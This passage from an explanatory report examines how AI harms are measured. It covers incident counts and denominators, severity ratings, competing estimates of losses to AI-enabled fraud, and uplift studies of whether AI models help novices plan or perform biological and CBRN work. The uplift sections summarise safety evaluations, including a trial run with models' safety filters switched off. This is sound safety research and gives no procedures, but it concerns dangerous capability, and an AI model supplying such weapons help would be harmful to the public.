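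The company also interprets "incident" broadly. Its list of major incidents for the third quarter includes two that would not belong in a count of fraud or abuse. One is a picture of a flooded television studio that served as a warning about fakes. The other is a police department's photograph of seized drugs, which ChatGPT had altered when someone used it to add the department's logo.

Resemble AI uses media reach to show how serious incidents are, and this works even less well. Its annual report gives a combined reach of 296.4 billion for 2025, "roughly 37 times the global internet population", but that is the multiple for the whole world population of about 8 billion.

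The total is so high because of how the company appears to calculate reach. The 81 per cent of incidents that only one outlet covered had an average reach of 112 million each and made up almost half of the total. Hardly any news article has that many readers. Resemble AI probably counted an outlet's whole audience every time it ran a story, which would count regular readers repeatedly.

Even an accurate figure would show how many people read about a deepfake, not how many it hurt. The report lists a reach of 156.3 billion for attacks on brands and reputations and 22.1 billion for AI-made child sexual abuse material, so by this measure fake endorsements and similar attacks were seven times as serious as the abuse of children. Corporate fraud has the lowest reach, at 8.5 billion, which Resemble AI attributes partly to companies not disclosing it.

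### Turning counts into rates

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of denominators "the single most important unsolved measurement challenge in AI governance today". For deepfakes, the denominator could be the number of synthetic files made, people who see them, or situations in which a fake could do harm. Nobody records any of these. Each would produce a different rate from the same incidents, so the choice depends partly on what the rate is for.

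Santoro makes an exception for self-driving cars, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues, whose project Santoro appears to have advised, did this for the United States. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while miles driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4. But they had to estimate the 2025 mileage from announcements by one company, Waymo, and a rough figure for its market share.

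Mengesha and colleagues could not do the same for deepfake investment scams. Matching entries in the AIID rose from 13 in 2024 to 21 in 2025. The right denominator would be the number of scam attempts that reached people, which only the scammers know. The number of Americans online is available, but it has barely changed since 2023, so dividing by it would reproduce the trend in the count. They classed the trend as "unclassifiable".

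Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a paper about insuring AI agents, compared the growth of incidents with the growth of usage. Their incident index averages four series, each set to 1 in its first year where possible:

- AIID incidents that involve generative or frontier AI
- lawsuits over such systems
- OpenAI's published figures on content moderation and reports of child abuse material
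- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and reports of child abuse material

The usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, the number of daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and, with double weight, companies' spending on access to models.

From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80 per cent. Trout and colleagues recalculated this ratio leaving out each series in turn, then each pair, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. They conclude that frontier AI is probably becoming more reliable per use.

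Trout and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. They have only three yearly data points, and several series have no figures for 2023. The index combines actual harm, misuse that companies caught in time, and claims not yet proved in court. A company that spends more on detection will find more violations. In the usage data, models that reason at length process far more text for the same task, and Google's figures include the AI in ordinary searches. Trout and colleagues also suspect that growing under-reporting affects the AIID more than growing media attention does.

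That last bias could explain the whole result. Even if harm per use stayed the same, so that harm grew 19-fold as usage did, the incident index would rise only 3.8-fold if the share of harms that reach public records fell to a fifth of its earlier level. That is quite possible, because journalists, courts and a hundred or so volunteers cannot handle 19 times as many cases in two years, and chatbot mistakes are no longer newsworthy. Leaving out one or two series at a time does not test for this bias, because it may affect all the public series.

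The only comparison in the paper that takes both figures from the same company is much less encouraging than the others. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while messages to ChatGPT rose 5.8-fold, so the number of actions and reports per message fell by only about 12 per cent. Trout and colleagues suggest that better detection may have hidden some improvement.

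The OECD uses a simpler denominator on its front page, where it notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share could fall because AI is getting safer, or because newspapers are publishing more articles about AI companies' stock prices.

### Rating severity

An offensive chatbot reply and a death each count as one incident. A count therefore can't show whether the worst cases are getting worse, as Trout and colleagues suspect. They contrast a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with the lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Severity ratings are meant to capture this difference. The MIT tracker rates each incident from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and privacy harm. It rates direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the description only implies separately, which makes 30 ratings per incident.

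These ratings rank incidents but do not measure amounts of harm. The step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5, so an average rating has no clear meaning, and two incidents rated 2 do not add up to one rated 4. Most ratings are also at the bottom of the scale. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are rated 1, and only 10 are rated 5.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* uses these ratings to set priorities, but the result depends almost entirely on the method. Malicious content comes first and environmental harm last when the paper measures how far the ratings for direct harm extend up the scale. The order reverses when it measures how unevenly the incidents are spread across the five levels. The paper suggests that categories that rank high on the second measure may deserve closer attention.

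That seems a mistake. A category in which every incident had the same rating would score 0.462 on one of the paper's two main indices of unevenness, and environmental harm scores 0.461. Environmental harm comes first because almost all the incidents have the same, very low rating for it. The paper cautions that a high score doesn't mean greater severity, but then it is hard to see why the score should guide priorities.

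The ratings are only moderately reliable. Jiao and colleagues had two people independently code 150 incidents involving children. Agreement was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, on whether to flag a plausible worst case when reports did not confirm the harm. It was 0.73 on the category of harm, below the 0.80 that researchers usually require for firm conclusions. Allmendinger and colleagues report agreement of 0.92 between a language model and a human coder, but on labels such as the type of risk and who suffered the harm, not on severity. Coders can agree more easily on whether an incident was fraud than on how bad it was, especially when a news story doesn't say what happened to the victim.

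### Learning from single cases

Incident databases are more reliable when researchers use them to study how harm happens. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studied more than 200 AIID incidents and found six causal paths to harm. Three are intentional: people build a system to do harm, misuse a system meant for something else, or attack an AI system. The other three are errors by the AI, failures of the people supervising it, and harm from a system that works as designed in a setting where its effects are bad. Hoffmann then checked the six paths against a random sample of 200 incidents.

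Media bias does little damage to this kind of research, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a route to harm exists. In Incident 1057, antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller", and Google's image search put them at the top of its results for that phrase. The search engine had matched words to pictures as designed, so a test for malfunctions would have found nothing wrong.

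Knowing the path also helps in choosing a remedy. In 2023, pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a "nudification" app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. Jiao and colleagues point out that the girls had never used the app, so safety settings for its users could not have protected them. Rules against misusing general-purpose image generators would not have stopped the app either, because it was built to make such pictures. The reports often lack this detail. In 48 of the 200 incidents in Hoffmann's sample, it was impossible to tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built one to do harm.

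Hoffmann draws two conclusions that this evidence doesn't fully support. The first is that the surge in AIID incidents is a sign that current efforts to prevent harm may be falling short, though Hoffmann acknowledges that the database reflects what journalists choose to cover. The second is that the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities", because many incidents involve simple, single-purpose systems. Those incidents show that a system need not be advanced to hurt people. But finding out whether advanced systems are more dangerous would require comparing rates of harm, and the AIID doesn't record how many systems of either kind people used without harm.

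## How reliable are estimates of money lost to AI-enabled fraud?

Dollar totals, unlike incident counts, give a $5 million fraud more weight than a $500 one. But totals for AI-enabled fraud vary widely with the estimation method. Published figures for the United States in 2025 include $893 million and $6.3 billion, and a forecast of $40 billion for 2027 is cited alongside them.

### Complaints to the FBI

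The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints (2.2 per cent) carry the label "AI Related", with losses of $893 million (4.3 per cent of the total).

Each complaint has at most one crime type, such as extortion or investment fraud, but can also have labels that the FBI uses only for tracking. The AI label applies if the information in the complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". FBI analysts review complaints "as appropriate", but the definition doesn't require anyone to establish that the criminal used AI.

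Read literally, the FBI's label covers a woman who sent money after a call that used a clone of her son's voice. It also covers a man who sent $50,000 to a website advertising an "AI trading bot", even if the bot never existed and the scammers wrote every word themselves. It would even cover someone who mentions asking ChatGPT whether an email was genuine. The FBI doesn't separate these kinds of complaint. Fake trading bots could account for much of the money, because investment fraud makes up at least $632 million of the $893 million.

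SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade-press article, calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That would be true of the harm attributable to AI only if AI had caused every loss in the total.

The figure could also be far too low, since most victims never complain to the FBI and many who do can't tell that a chatbot wrote the messages they received. The FBI reports that investment fraud of all kinds cost more than $8 billion, and concludes that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". That is plausible, but the numbers would look the same if most investment scammers had not used AI.

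The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints ($20,700). This doesn't mean that AI doubles what a scammer can steal, because investment fraud, which causes unusually large losses, made up 19 per cent of AI-related complaints and only 7 per cent of all complaints. Within investment fraud, the average loss was $145,000 for complaints that mentioned AI and $118,500 overall. Even that smaller gap may have nothing to do with AI, because people who lose more may write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

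### Surveying the public

Surveys can reach victims who never file a complaint. For *United States of Scams* (2026), Gallup surveyed 5,173 US adults in January and February 2026. It asked whether, during 2025, a scammer had deceived them or someone in their household into losing money or giving access to a financial account. It told them to leave out identity theft and fraudulent card charges unless someone had personally tricked them. Those who said yes described only their household's most costly scam and gave the amount originally lost, even if they later got it back.

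Gallup's national total is the product of three numbers:

267.2 million adults × 5.8% personally scammed × $4,371 mean loss ≈ $68 billion

That is about 15 million victims. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the money runs from $33 billion to $114 billion.

Respondents judged that about 12 per cent of the scams involved AI or a deepfake. Twelve per cent of the $68 billion, which is roughly $8 billion or nine times the FBI's figure, would be a poor estimate of losses to AI scams, because these may cost more or less than other scams. The share also comes from only about 57 of the 472 people who described a scam. Some of the 472 described a scam that happened to someone else in the household, and Gallup left those scams out of the $68 billion.

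Gallup's 12 per cent is more than five times the AI share of FBI complaints. One likely reason is that Gallup asked about AI directly, while the FBI's label depends on what a complaint mentions. People who are asked directly recall details they would otherwise have left out, but they are also more likely to guess whether AI was involved.

The gap between the two overall totals is easier to explain. Gallup's number of victims is 15 times the FBI's number of complaints, but its dollar total is only about 3.3 times as large, partly because small losses are less likely to be reported. Victims reported only 3 per cent of scams under $125 to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, or federal law enforcement, compared with 20 per cent of those costing $2,000 or more. The FBI's total also includes money that Gallup would have missed, such as $1.6 billion lost by people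 outside the United States and much of the $3 billion lost to business email compromise, which mainly targets companies.

One comparison suggests that some of the survey answers are wrong. Respondents said that 7 per cent of scams were reported to federal law enforcement, which would be about a million reports. The FBI received only 453,000 complaints of online fraud from around the world in 2025. Other agencies must have taken some reports, and the 7 per cent represents only about 33 people. But some respondents may also not have reported the scam they said they had, or may have misdated an older scam to 2025.

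Other surveys give very different numbers of victims. Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025) estimates that 87.5 million American adults experienced a scam in a year, with at least $42.7 billion in losses that nobody refunded. TechRadar reports that the security company F-Secure estimates 40 million victims. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions, since a person can "experience" a scam without losing any money.

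The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates losses by scaling up the FBI's figures instead of running a survey. It estimates that all online crime cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025 and that AI-enabled fraud cost them $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both estimates, and the one for cryptocurrency, are about 7.1 times the FBI's figures, so the method seems to assume that victims report one dollar in seven, whatever the crime. If people report large losses much more often than small ones, as Gallup found, the multiplier for money should be lower than the multiplier for victims. The $6.3 billion also includes the fake trading bot scams that the FBI labels as AI-related. The $148.2 billion should already include the $6.3 billion, because the FBI counts AI-related losses in its overall total,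 although beSpacific writes that AI fraud "added another" $6.3 billion.

### How one answer moves a national total by billions

Florêncio and Herley, two Microsoft researchers, explained in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) why surveys of losses are much less reliable than surveys of opinion. The title refers to surveys in which men report more female sexual partners, on average, than women report male ones. The two averages should be about equal, and much of the gap comes from a few men who claim very large numbers.

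Estimates of fraud losses have the same weakness because the losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large ones make up most of the total. In Gallup's survey, the median loss across all the scams people described was $500 and the mean was $5,578. A yes-or-no opinion poll doesn't have this problem because no answer can be far larger than the rest.

A single answer can greatly affect Gallup's $68 billion estimate, because each of the 5,173 respondents stands for about 51,700 adults. Roughly 300 respondents had personally lost money, an average of $4,371 each, or about $1.3 million in total. The estimate scales that total up to the population.

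Suppose one respondent who had reported no loss instead claims to have lost $100,000:

$100,000 × 51,700 ≈ $5.2 billion

One respondent's report of a $100,000 loss adds $5.2 billion to the survey's estimate of national losses, nearly six times the FBI's figure for AI-related losses. If the respondent actually lost $10,000 and typed an extra zero, about $4.7 billion of that increase is false. If the respondent also reports that the fraud involved AI or a deepfake, an estimate of AI-enabled fraud from the same survey rises by $5.2 billion too.

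Florêncio and Herley describe a 2006 FTC survey of identity theft in which two people's answers would have added $37 billion to the estimate, more than everyone else's answers combined.

Mistakes like these don't cancel out, because reported losses can't be negative. Non-victims also far outnumber victims, so the same error rate produces more false reports than missed ones. If 1 per cent of the roughly 4,870 respondents who had not personally lost money wrongly said that they had, Gallup would count 49 false victims, but it would miss only 3 if 1 per cent of the 300 real victims forgot their scam.

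Chance can also make a survey's estimate too low, because a survey of a few thousand people will usually miss rare, very large losses. In 2025, 18,589 people who complained to the FBI about crimes involving cryptocurrency had lost more than $100,000 each. That is about one for every 14,000 American adults, so a survey of 5,173 people has only about a 30 per cent chance of including someone like them. If it includes none, its total leaves out at least $1.9 billion of losses that victims reported. If it includes one who lost $500,000, its total goes up by $26 billion, which greatly exaggerates losses of this kind.

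Gallup's confidence interval for the mean loss covers only part of the uncertainty. Gallup calculated it by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the answers it already had and seeing how much the result varies. The interval reflects how much the estimate depends on a few large answers, but it doesn't account for the possibility that those answers are false, or for kinds of loss that nobody in the sample had suffered.

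Complaints to the FBI miss most small losses but include thousands of very large ones, which account for most of the money lost. They are therefore a better guide to the most expensive frauds, while a survey is better for estimating how common it is to lose any money.

### Adding up news stories

*Deepfakes cost billions as incidents hit 114 countries* (2026), by Surfshark, a company that sells online privacy software, puts worldwide losses from deepfake fraud at $3.91 billion between 2020 and September 2026, including $2.52 billion in 2025. The total adds up losses from 768 fraud incidents listed by the AI Incident Database, Resemble AI and the OECD's monitor. These sources rely on press reports, so the total depends on what journalists cover.

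The average is $5.1 million per incident, more than a thousand times the average loss in Gallup's survey. Some of these incidents are whole schemes with many victims. Others are single frauds, which tend to be large because newspapers are unlikely to report a loss of $500. The engineering firm Arup, for example, lost $25 million after a deepfake video call.

Surfshark counted $705 million in US losses over nearly seven years, less than the AI-related losses the FBI reported for 2025 alone. Either the press missed most deepfake fraud or the FBI's label covers a lot of fraud that involved no deepfakes, and probably both.

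Adding up losses from press reports can also count the same money twice. *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor, lists "$893 million in US losses" among its "notable incidents". This is the FBI's national total for the year, so adding it to the individual cases would count many victims again. Surfshark's total for each quarter of 2026 is well below $893 million, so it doesn't seem to have counted this figure as a 2026 loss.

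Surfshark's figures for past periods also change. In October 2025 it put losses for that year so far at about $1 billion and losses for 2024 at nearly $400 million, according to IT-Online. A year later, its figure for the first three quarters of 2025 was $1.26 billion, and the one for 2024 had fallen to $335 million. Some of the increase for 2025 may come from a change of sources, since in January Surfshark (2026) was still using only the AI Incident Database and Resemble AI. Cases that reached the news months after the fraud may also have contributed.

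The latest figures for deepfake fraud are hard to interpret. Recorded losses fell from $1.26 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $452 million, $315 million and $206 million in the next three quarters. Deepfake fraud may have become less costly, or the largest cases from 2026 may not be known yet.

### Deloitte's $40 billion

The largest figure in circulation is a forecast. In *Generative AI is expected to magnify the risk of deepfakes and other fraud in banking* (2024), the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion in 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. It put annual growth at 32 per cent, but four years at that rate would bring losses to about $37 billion.

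Deloitte's starting figure nearly matches the $12.5 billion in losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI in 2023, so it can't be a measure of AI-enabled fraud. Deloitte seems to have taken online fraud in general and assumed that AI would make it grow quickly. The projected $40 billion would therefore include romance scams by people typing their own messages and fake shops that never deliver.

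So far the forecast looks accurate. Growth of 32 per cent a year from $12.3 billion gives $21.4 billion for 2025, and the FBI recorded $20.9 billion. But this is weak evidence about AI, because losses grew faster before generative AI was widely available. Reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or 57 per cent a year. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and losses grew by about 27 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. AI may still have added to them, since growth might have slowed even more without it. But a forecast that ignored AI and extended the earlier trend at a slower rate could have been equally accurate.

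The $40 billion forecast is for 2027 and covers fraud with or without AI, but marketing material often shortens it to "$40 billion in AI fraud" and sometimes presents it as money that victims have already lost. That amount is 45 times the FBI's 2025 figure for AI-related losses and almost twice its figure for losses from all internet crime.

### Criminals' revenue, victims' losses and the cost of defence

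Even an accurate total would need to specify whose money it includes. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) separates criminals' revenue from victims' losses and from society's spending on defence. It also distinguishes victims' direct losses from indirect losses to the rest of society, such as the cost of people no longer trusting online banking.

Suppose a scammer uses a cloned voice to persuade a couple to send $10,000, which is the criminal's revenue. The couple's direct loss includes that $10,000, plus overdraft fees and the two days they spend on the phone to their bank, so adding the criminal's revenue to their loss would count the $10,000 twice. The bank spends $2 million on software to detect cloned voices, which is a defence cost. Some other customers hear about the fraud and stop banking by phone, which is an indirect loss.

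Published figures don't cover these categories consistently. The FBI lists total losses of $0 for 16 AI-related complaints of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment. Its ransomware figures don't normally include lost business, wages, files or equipment, or the cost of hiring someone to repair the damage, and some victims don't report an amount. A hospital that refused to pay a ransom but closed for a week could therefore add nothing to the total.

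Loss estimates can also exceed what criminals gain, because some include money that was later recovered. In 3,900 cases in 2025, the FBI worked with banks to freeze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal. The frozen money never became criminal revenue, but Gallup's survey would still count it as a loss, because Gallup asked people how much they originally lost.

Defence costs can also rise while losses fall. If banks spend heavily on detecting cloned voices and the spending works, victims lose less and loss estimates fall, but AI misuse could still cost society more than before. None of the figures from the FBI, Gallup or Surfshark includes that spending.

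Indirect losses are the hardest to count. One woman Gallup interviewed lost money to a fraudulent social media advertisement and was then afraid to buy her daughter's birthday jewellery from Etsy, an online marketplace. No estimate includes the sale an honest seller lost as a result.

### Harm without a price

Some of the worst harm hardly appears in dollar totals. In 2025, the FBI received 214 AI-related complaints about crimes against children, with combined losses of $9,866. That was about 0.001% of all AI-related losses, so setting priorities by money lost would give these cases almost no weight.

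The FBI's figures for sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual images, have the same problem. They cover cases with and without AI. People under 20 made 11,316 complaints and lost an average of $115. People aged 60 or over made 6,121 complaints and lost an average of $2,433. Measured in money, the harm to the older group is more than eleven times as large, mainly because teenagers have less money to take.

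Fear and shame also don't depend on the final loss. In Gallup's survey, 73 per cent of people whose household had lost money to a scam said it had damaged their mental health or wellbeing. Even among those who recovered everything, 38 per cent described the scam as a severe or moderate financial hardship. One woman lost $100, enough for a month of petrol, while her family was relying on food pantries. A loss estimate gives her loss a thousandth of the weight of a wealthy investor's $100,000 loss.

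Loss figures also arrive late. The FBI published its totals for 2025 in April 2026, and Gallup followed in June, so a fraud from January 2025 took well over a year to appear in either. The FBI had not used the AI label in earlier years, so it cannot make a year-on-year comparison until it has its totals for 2026.

Some losses take even longer to appear in complaints or surveys, because the victims don't know they have lost money. In cryptocurrency investment fraud, scammers show people fake profits to keep them paying, sometimes for months. The FBI contacted 3,780 victims of this fraud in 2025, and 78 per cent of them had not realised they were being scammed.

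## What do uplift studies show that counts cannot?

The fraud totals don't show how much money victims would have lost if the criminals had not used AI, and counts of files and incidents have the same limitation. Uplift studies test how much AI helps by having some people attempt a task with it and similar people attempt the task without it. Most of these studies concern biology and hacking, where governments and AI companies fear the worst damage, but researchers have also used the method on phishing emails.

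### How the experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether AI helps beginners pick locks. They recruit 200 people who have never tried it and randomly assign them to two groups of 100. One group can use the internet and an AI model. The other, the control group, can use only the internet. After a day, 15 people with AI have opened the lock, compared with 10 without it. The *risk ratio* is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, here 15% ÷ 10% = 1.5.

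Random assignment lets this comparison show cause. If people had chosen whether to use AI, the AI users might have done better because they were keener or more at ease with computers. Random assignment spreads such differences about evenly between the groups, so a gap in the results must come from AI or from luck. The control group gets the internet because much of what a beginner can learn from an AI model is also in textbooks and videos. Comparing AI users with people who had no help would count that information as a benefit of AI.

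Luck could explain much of the result in the lock example. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 0.7 to 3.2. AI might have tripled the success rate or cut it by almost a third, and 100 people per group are too few to tell.

Careful researchers also publish their choice of main outcome before they see any results, so that they can't later pick whichever outcome looks best. They keep the people who judge participants' work from knowing who had AI.

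In the equation H = N × p × L, this design measures only p, the chance of success, with and without AI. The risk ratio should be reported with the underlying rates, because doubling a one-in-a-million chance adds much less harm than raising a 20 per cent chance to 30 per cent.

### What benchmarks leave out

AI companies run benchmarks on the model alone far more often than they test people. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a current OpenAI benchmark in which the model has to predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI took the answers from 21 unpublished results by seven academics, so the model could not have read them. In another test, the model carries out laboratory work in a simulation.

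Benchmark tests are quick to repeat on every new model, and they can show that a model contains dangerous knowledge. They don't show whether a beginner would ask the right question, notice a wrong answer or be able to carry out the model's suggestions. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a preprint that is mainly about the gap between these scores and an estimate of real-world risk.

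In the largest uplift study of 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues asked 527 people with little or no relevant training to write plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some people had only a search engine, some had an unreleased AI model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

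The experts also rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better for 19 per cent of the biological plans and 69 per cent of the chemical ones, with the other two fields in between. All four fields exceeded the study's threshold of 10 per cent, so a test of the model's teaching alone would have flagged all of them. But the comparison with a control group, which used a search engine, found that the model made people's plans materially better only in the radiological field.

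"Materially better" was a demanding standard. At least one grade had to rise by a tenth of its scale, the rise had to be statistically significant, and both had to hold for people who started with the model and for people who revised with it. In the chemical field, the model seemed to help people improve the practical side of an existing plan, but not enough to meet the standard. So a study can find no material uplift even when the model gave some help.

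Requiring statistical significance also gives companies an incentive to test fewer people. A smaller study is less likely to find significant uplift, so a company that releases a model unless a study finds it could release more models this way. Gupta and colleagues tested at least 120 people in each field, so their study doesn't raise this concern. Amazon, which developed the model, retrained it and updated its filters for the radiological field. In follow-up tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

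Nobody carried out any of these plans, so the grades are experts' opinions of what would have happened. A plan that reads well may fail when the person who wrote it tries it.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether AI helps people do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, and participants worked with a harmless virus.

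Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants had the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Nobody taught either group the techniques. Participants received a goal for each task and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant, and had to work out the rest. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

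The main outcome, fixed in advance, was finishing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the easiest core task, keeping cells alive and growing, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the control group. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them.

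The difference in the cell task is just short of statistical significance across all participants, but is significant among the 128 who attended nearly every session. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI may have affected who kept coming, in which case the people who stayed are no longer randomly split. One significant result is also not very surprising given several tasks and two ways of counting participants.

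Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They assumed that AI's effects on the different tasks are related, so the results from each task affect the estimates for the others. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the main outcome only by coincidence.) Under this model, the chance that AI helps at all is about 85 per cent.

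The best single guess is therefore a modest benefit. This finding is weaker than the headline result because it depends on assumptions that nobody fixed in advance, but it uses much more of the data than the headline result, which relies on nine people who finished.

### What the null result can exclude

The lack of a significant difference does not show that AI had no effect. The control group's success rate was 6.6 per cent, and the interval for the main outcome runs from AI lowering that rate to about 1.6 per cent to AI raising it to about 17 per cent. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had a higher success rate than the control group.

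The tasks were harder than Hong and colleagues expected, which made the trial too small. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial's result does rule out large effects. If the models of mid-2025 had made the average novice five times as likely to finish, about 25 people in the AI group should have finished. Some fears about AI and biology involve effects of that size.

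The average result from a trial with 77 people in the AI group provides very little evidence about a person who is one in a thousand, such as someone unusually gifted at getting good answers from AI. Even if none of the 77 had finished, the true success rate could have been nearly 4 per cent. This limitation matters less for fraud, where the average criminal is a good guide to total harm, than for a weapon that one successful person could use to kill many thousands of people.

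The trial's conditions could also have biased the result in either direction. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they received the newest models without filters, which made the task easier than in real life. They also worked only 20 hours a week, couldn't ask anyone for help and were paid by the hour, so they may have been less persistent than someone committed to a cause. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in an essay for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that it isn't yet clear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

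### Why novices did better at a desk

A study of computer-based biology tasks found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult problems from eight benchmarks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores.

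The design was weaker than Active Site's. Ten people without a scientific background did all the written problems, switching between using AI and working without it from task to task on a fixed schedule. Another 47 people, who could program, mostly did one task each. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so beating them is less impressive than it sounds. But these flaws alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large.

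The two studies' results probably differ mainly because success was defined differently. In the desk study, success meant giving the right answer, which a novice could copy from the AI. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than the novices who used them, so the result is close to a benchmark score for the models. In the laboratory study, novices had to carry out the work by hand over days, and a novice who completed two tasks but failed a third did not count as a success in the main outcome.

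Many people attribute the difference to *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that comes from doing something and is hard to put into words. The trial provides some support for this, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. But more than half of the control group managed the cell task with the internet alone, although Hong and colleagues had expected the need for tacit knowledge to make it hard. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people who work in biosecurity rely too much on inexperience as a protection.

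In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went through the participants' conversations and notebooks for one core task and found that the AI had given bad advice. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many had also requested the wrong ones and then used those.

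According to the reanalysis, only 29 of the 77 people had a combination that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, or 41 per cent, compared with 16 per cent of the whole group. The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so 41 per cent is probably too high for an average novice with good advice. Even so, wrong answers from the AI caused much of the failure that had looked like poor manual skill.

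A repeat of the trial with current models could well find more uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make the mistakes that held people back in this task. These models also handle badly written questions better. Uplift would still be limited by the steps that people failed for other reasons, such as poor manual skill, which better chatbots don't improve.

How people used AI also affected the results. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to ask about. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. But those who used AI more did no better in the cell task, so more use alone would not have helped.

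### Are novices the right people to test?

Some critics think the trial should have tested people with scientific training, not novices. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science. The FBI concluded that a researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. People with training can tell good advice from bad, and may need help with only one or two steps. If AI helps them before it helps novices, a trial of novices will detect uplift late, possibly years after the greater danger began.

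The usual argument that novices matter more is that there are far more of them. Which group adds more risk depends on both how many people would attempt an attack and how much AI raises their chance of success in absolute terms. Suppose that 1,000 novices and 2 experts would attempt an attack, and that AI raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000 and an expert's from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. The risk ratio is 3 for novices and only 2 for experts, but each group adds the same 0.02 expected successes. A trial can measure the rise in the chance of success, but not how many people would try.

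Experts are harder to study because there are fewer of them, their time is expensive, and a recent graduate is hardly comparable to a professor with 20 years of experience, so the existing trials are small. Anthropic reported one in April 2026 in its system card (the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

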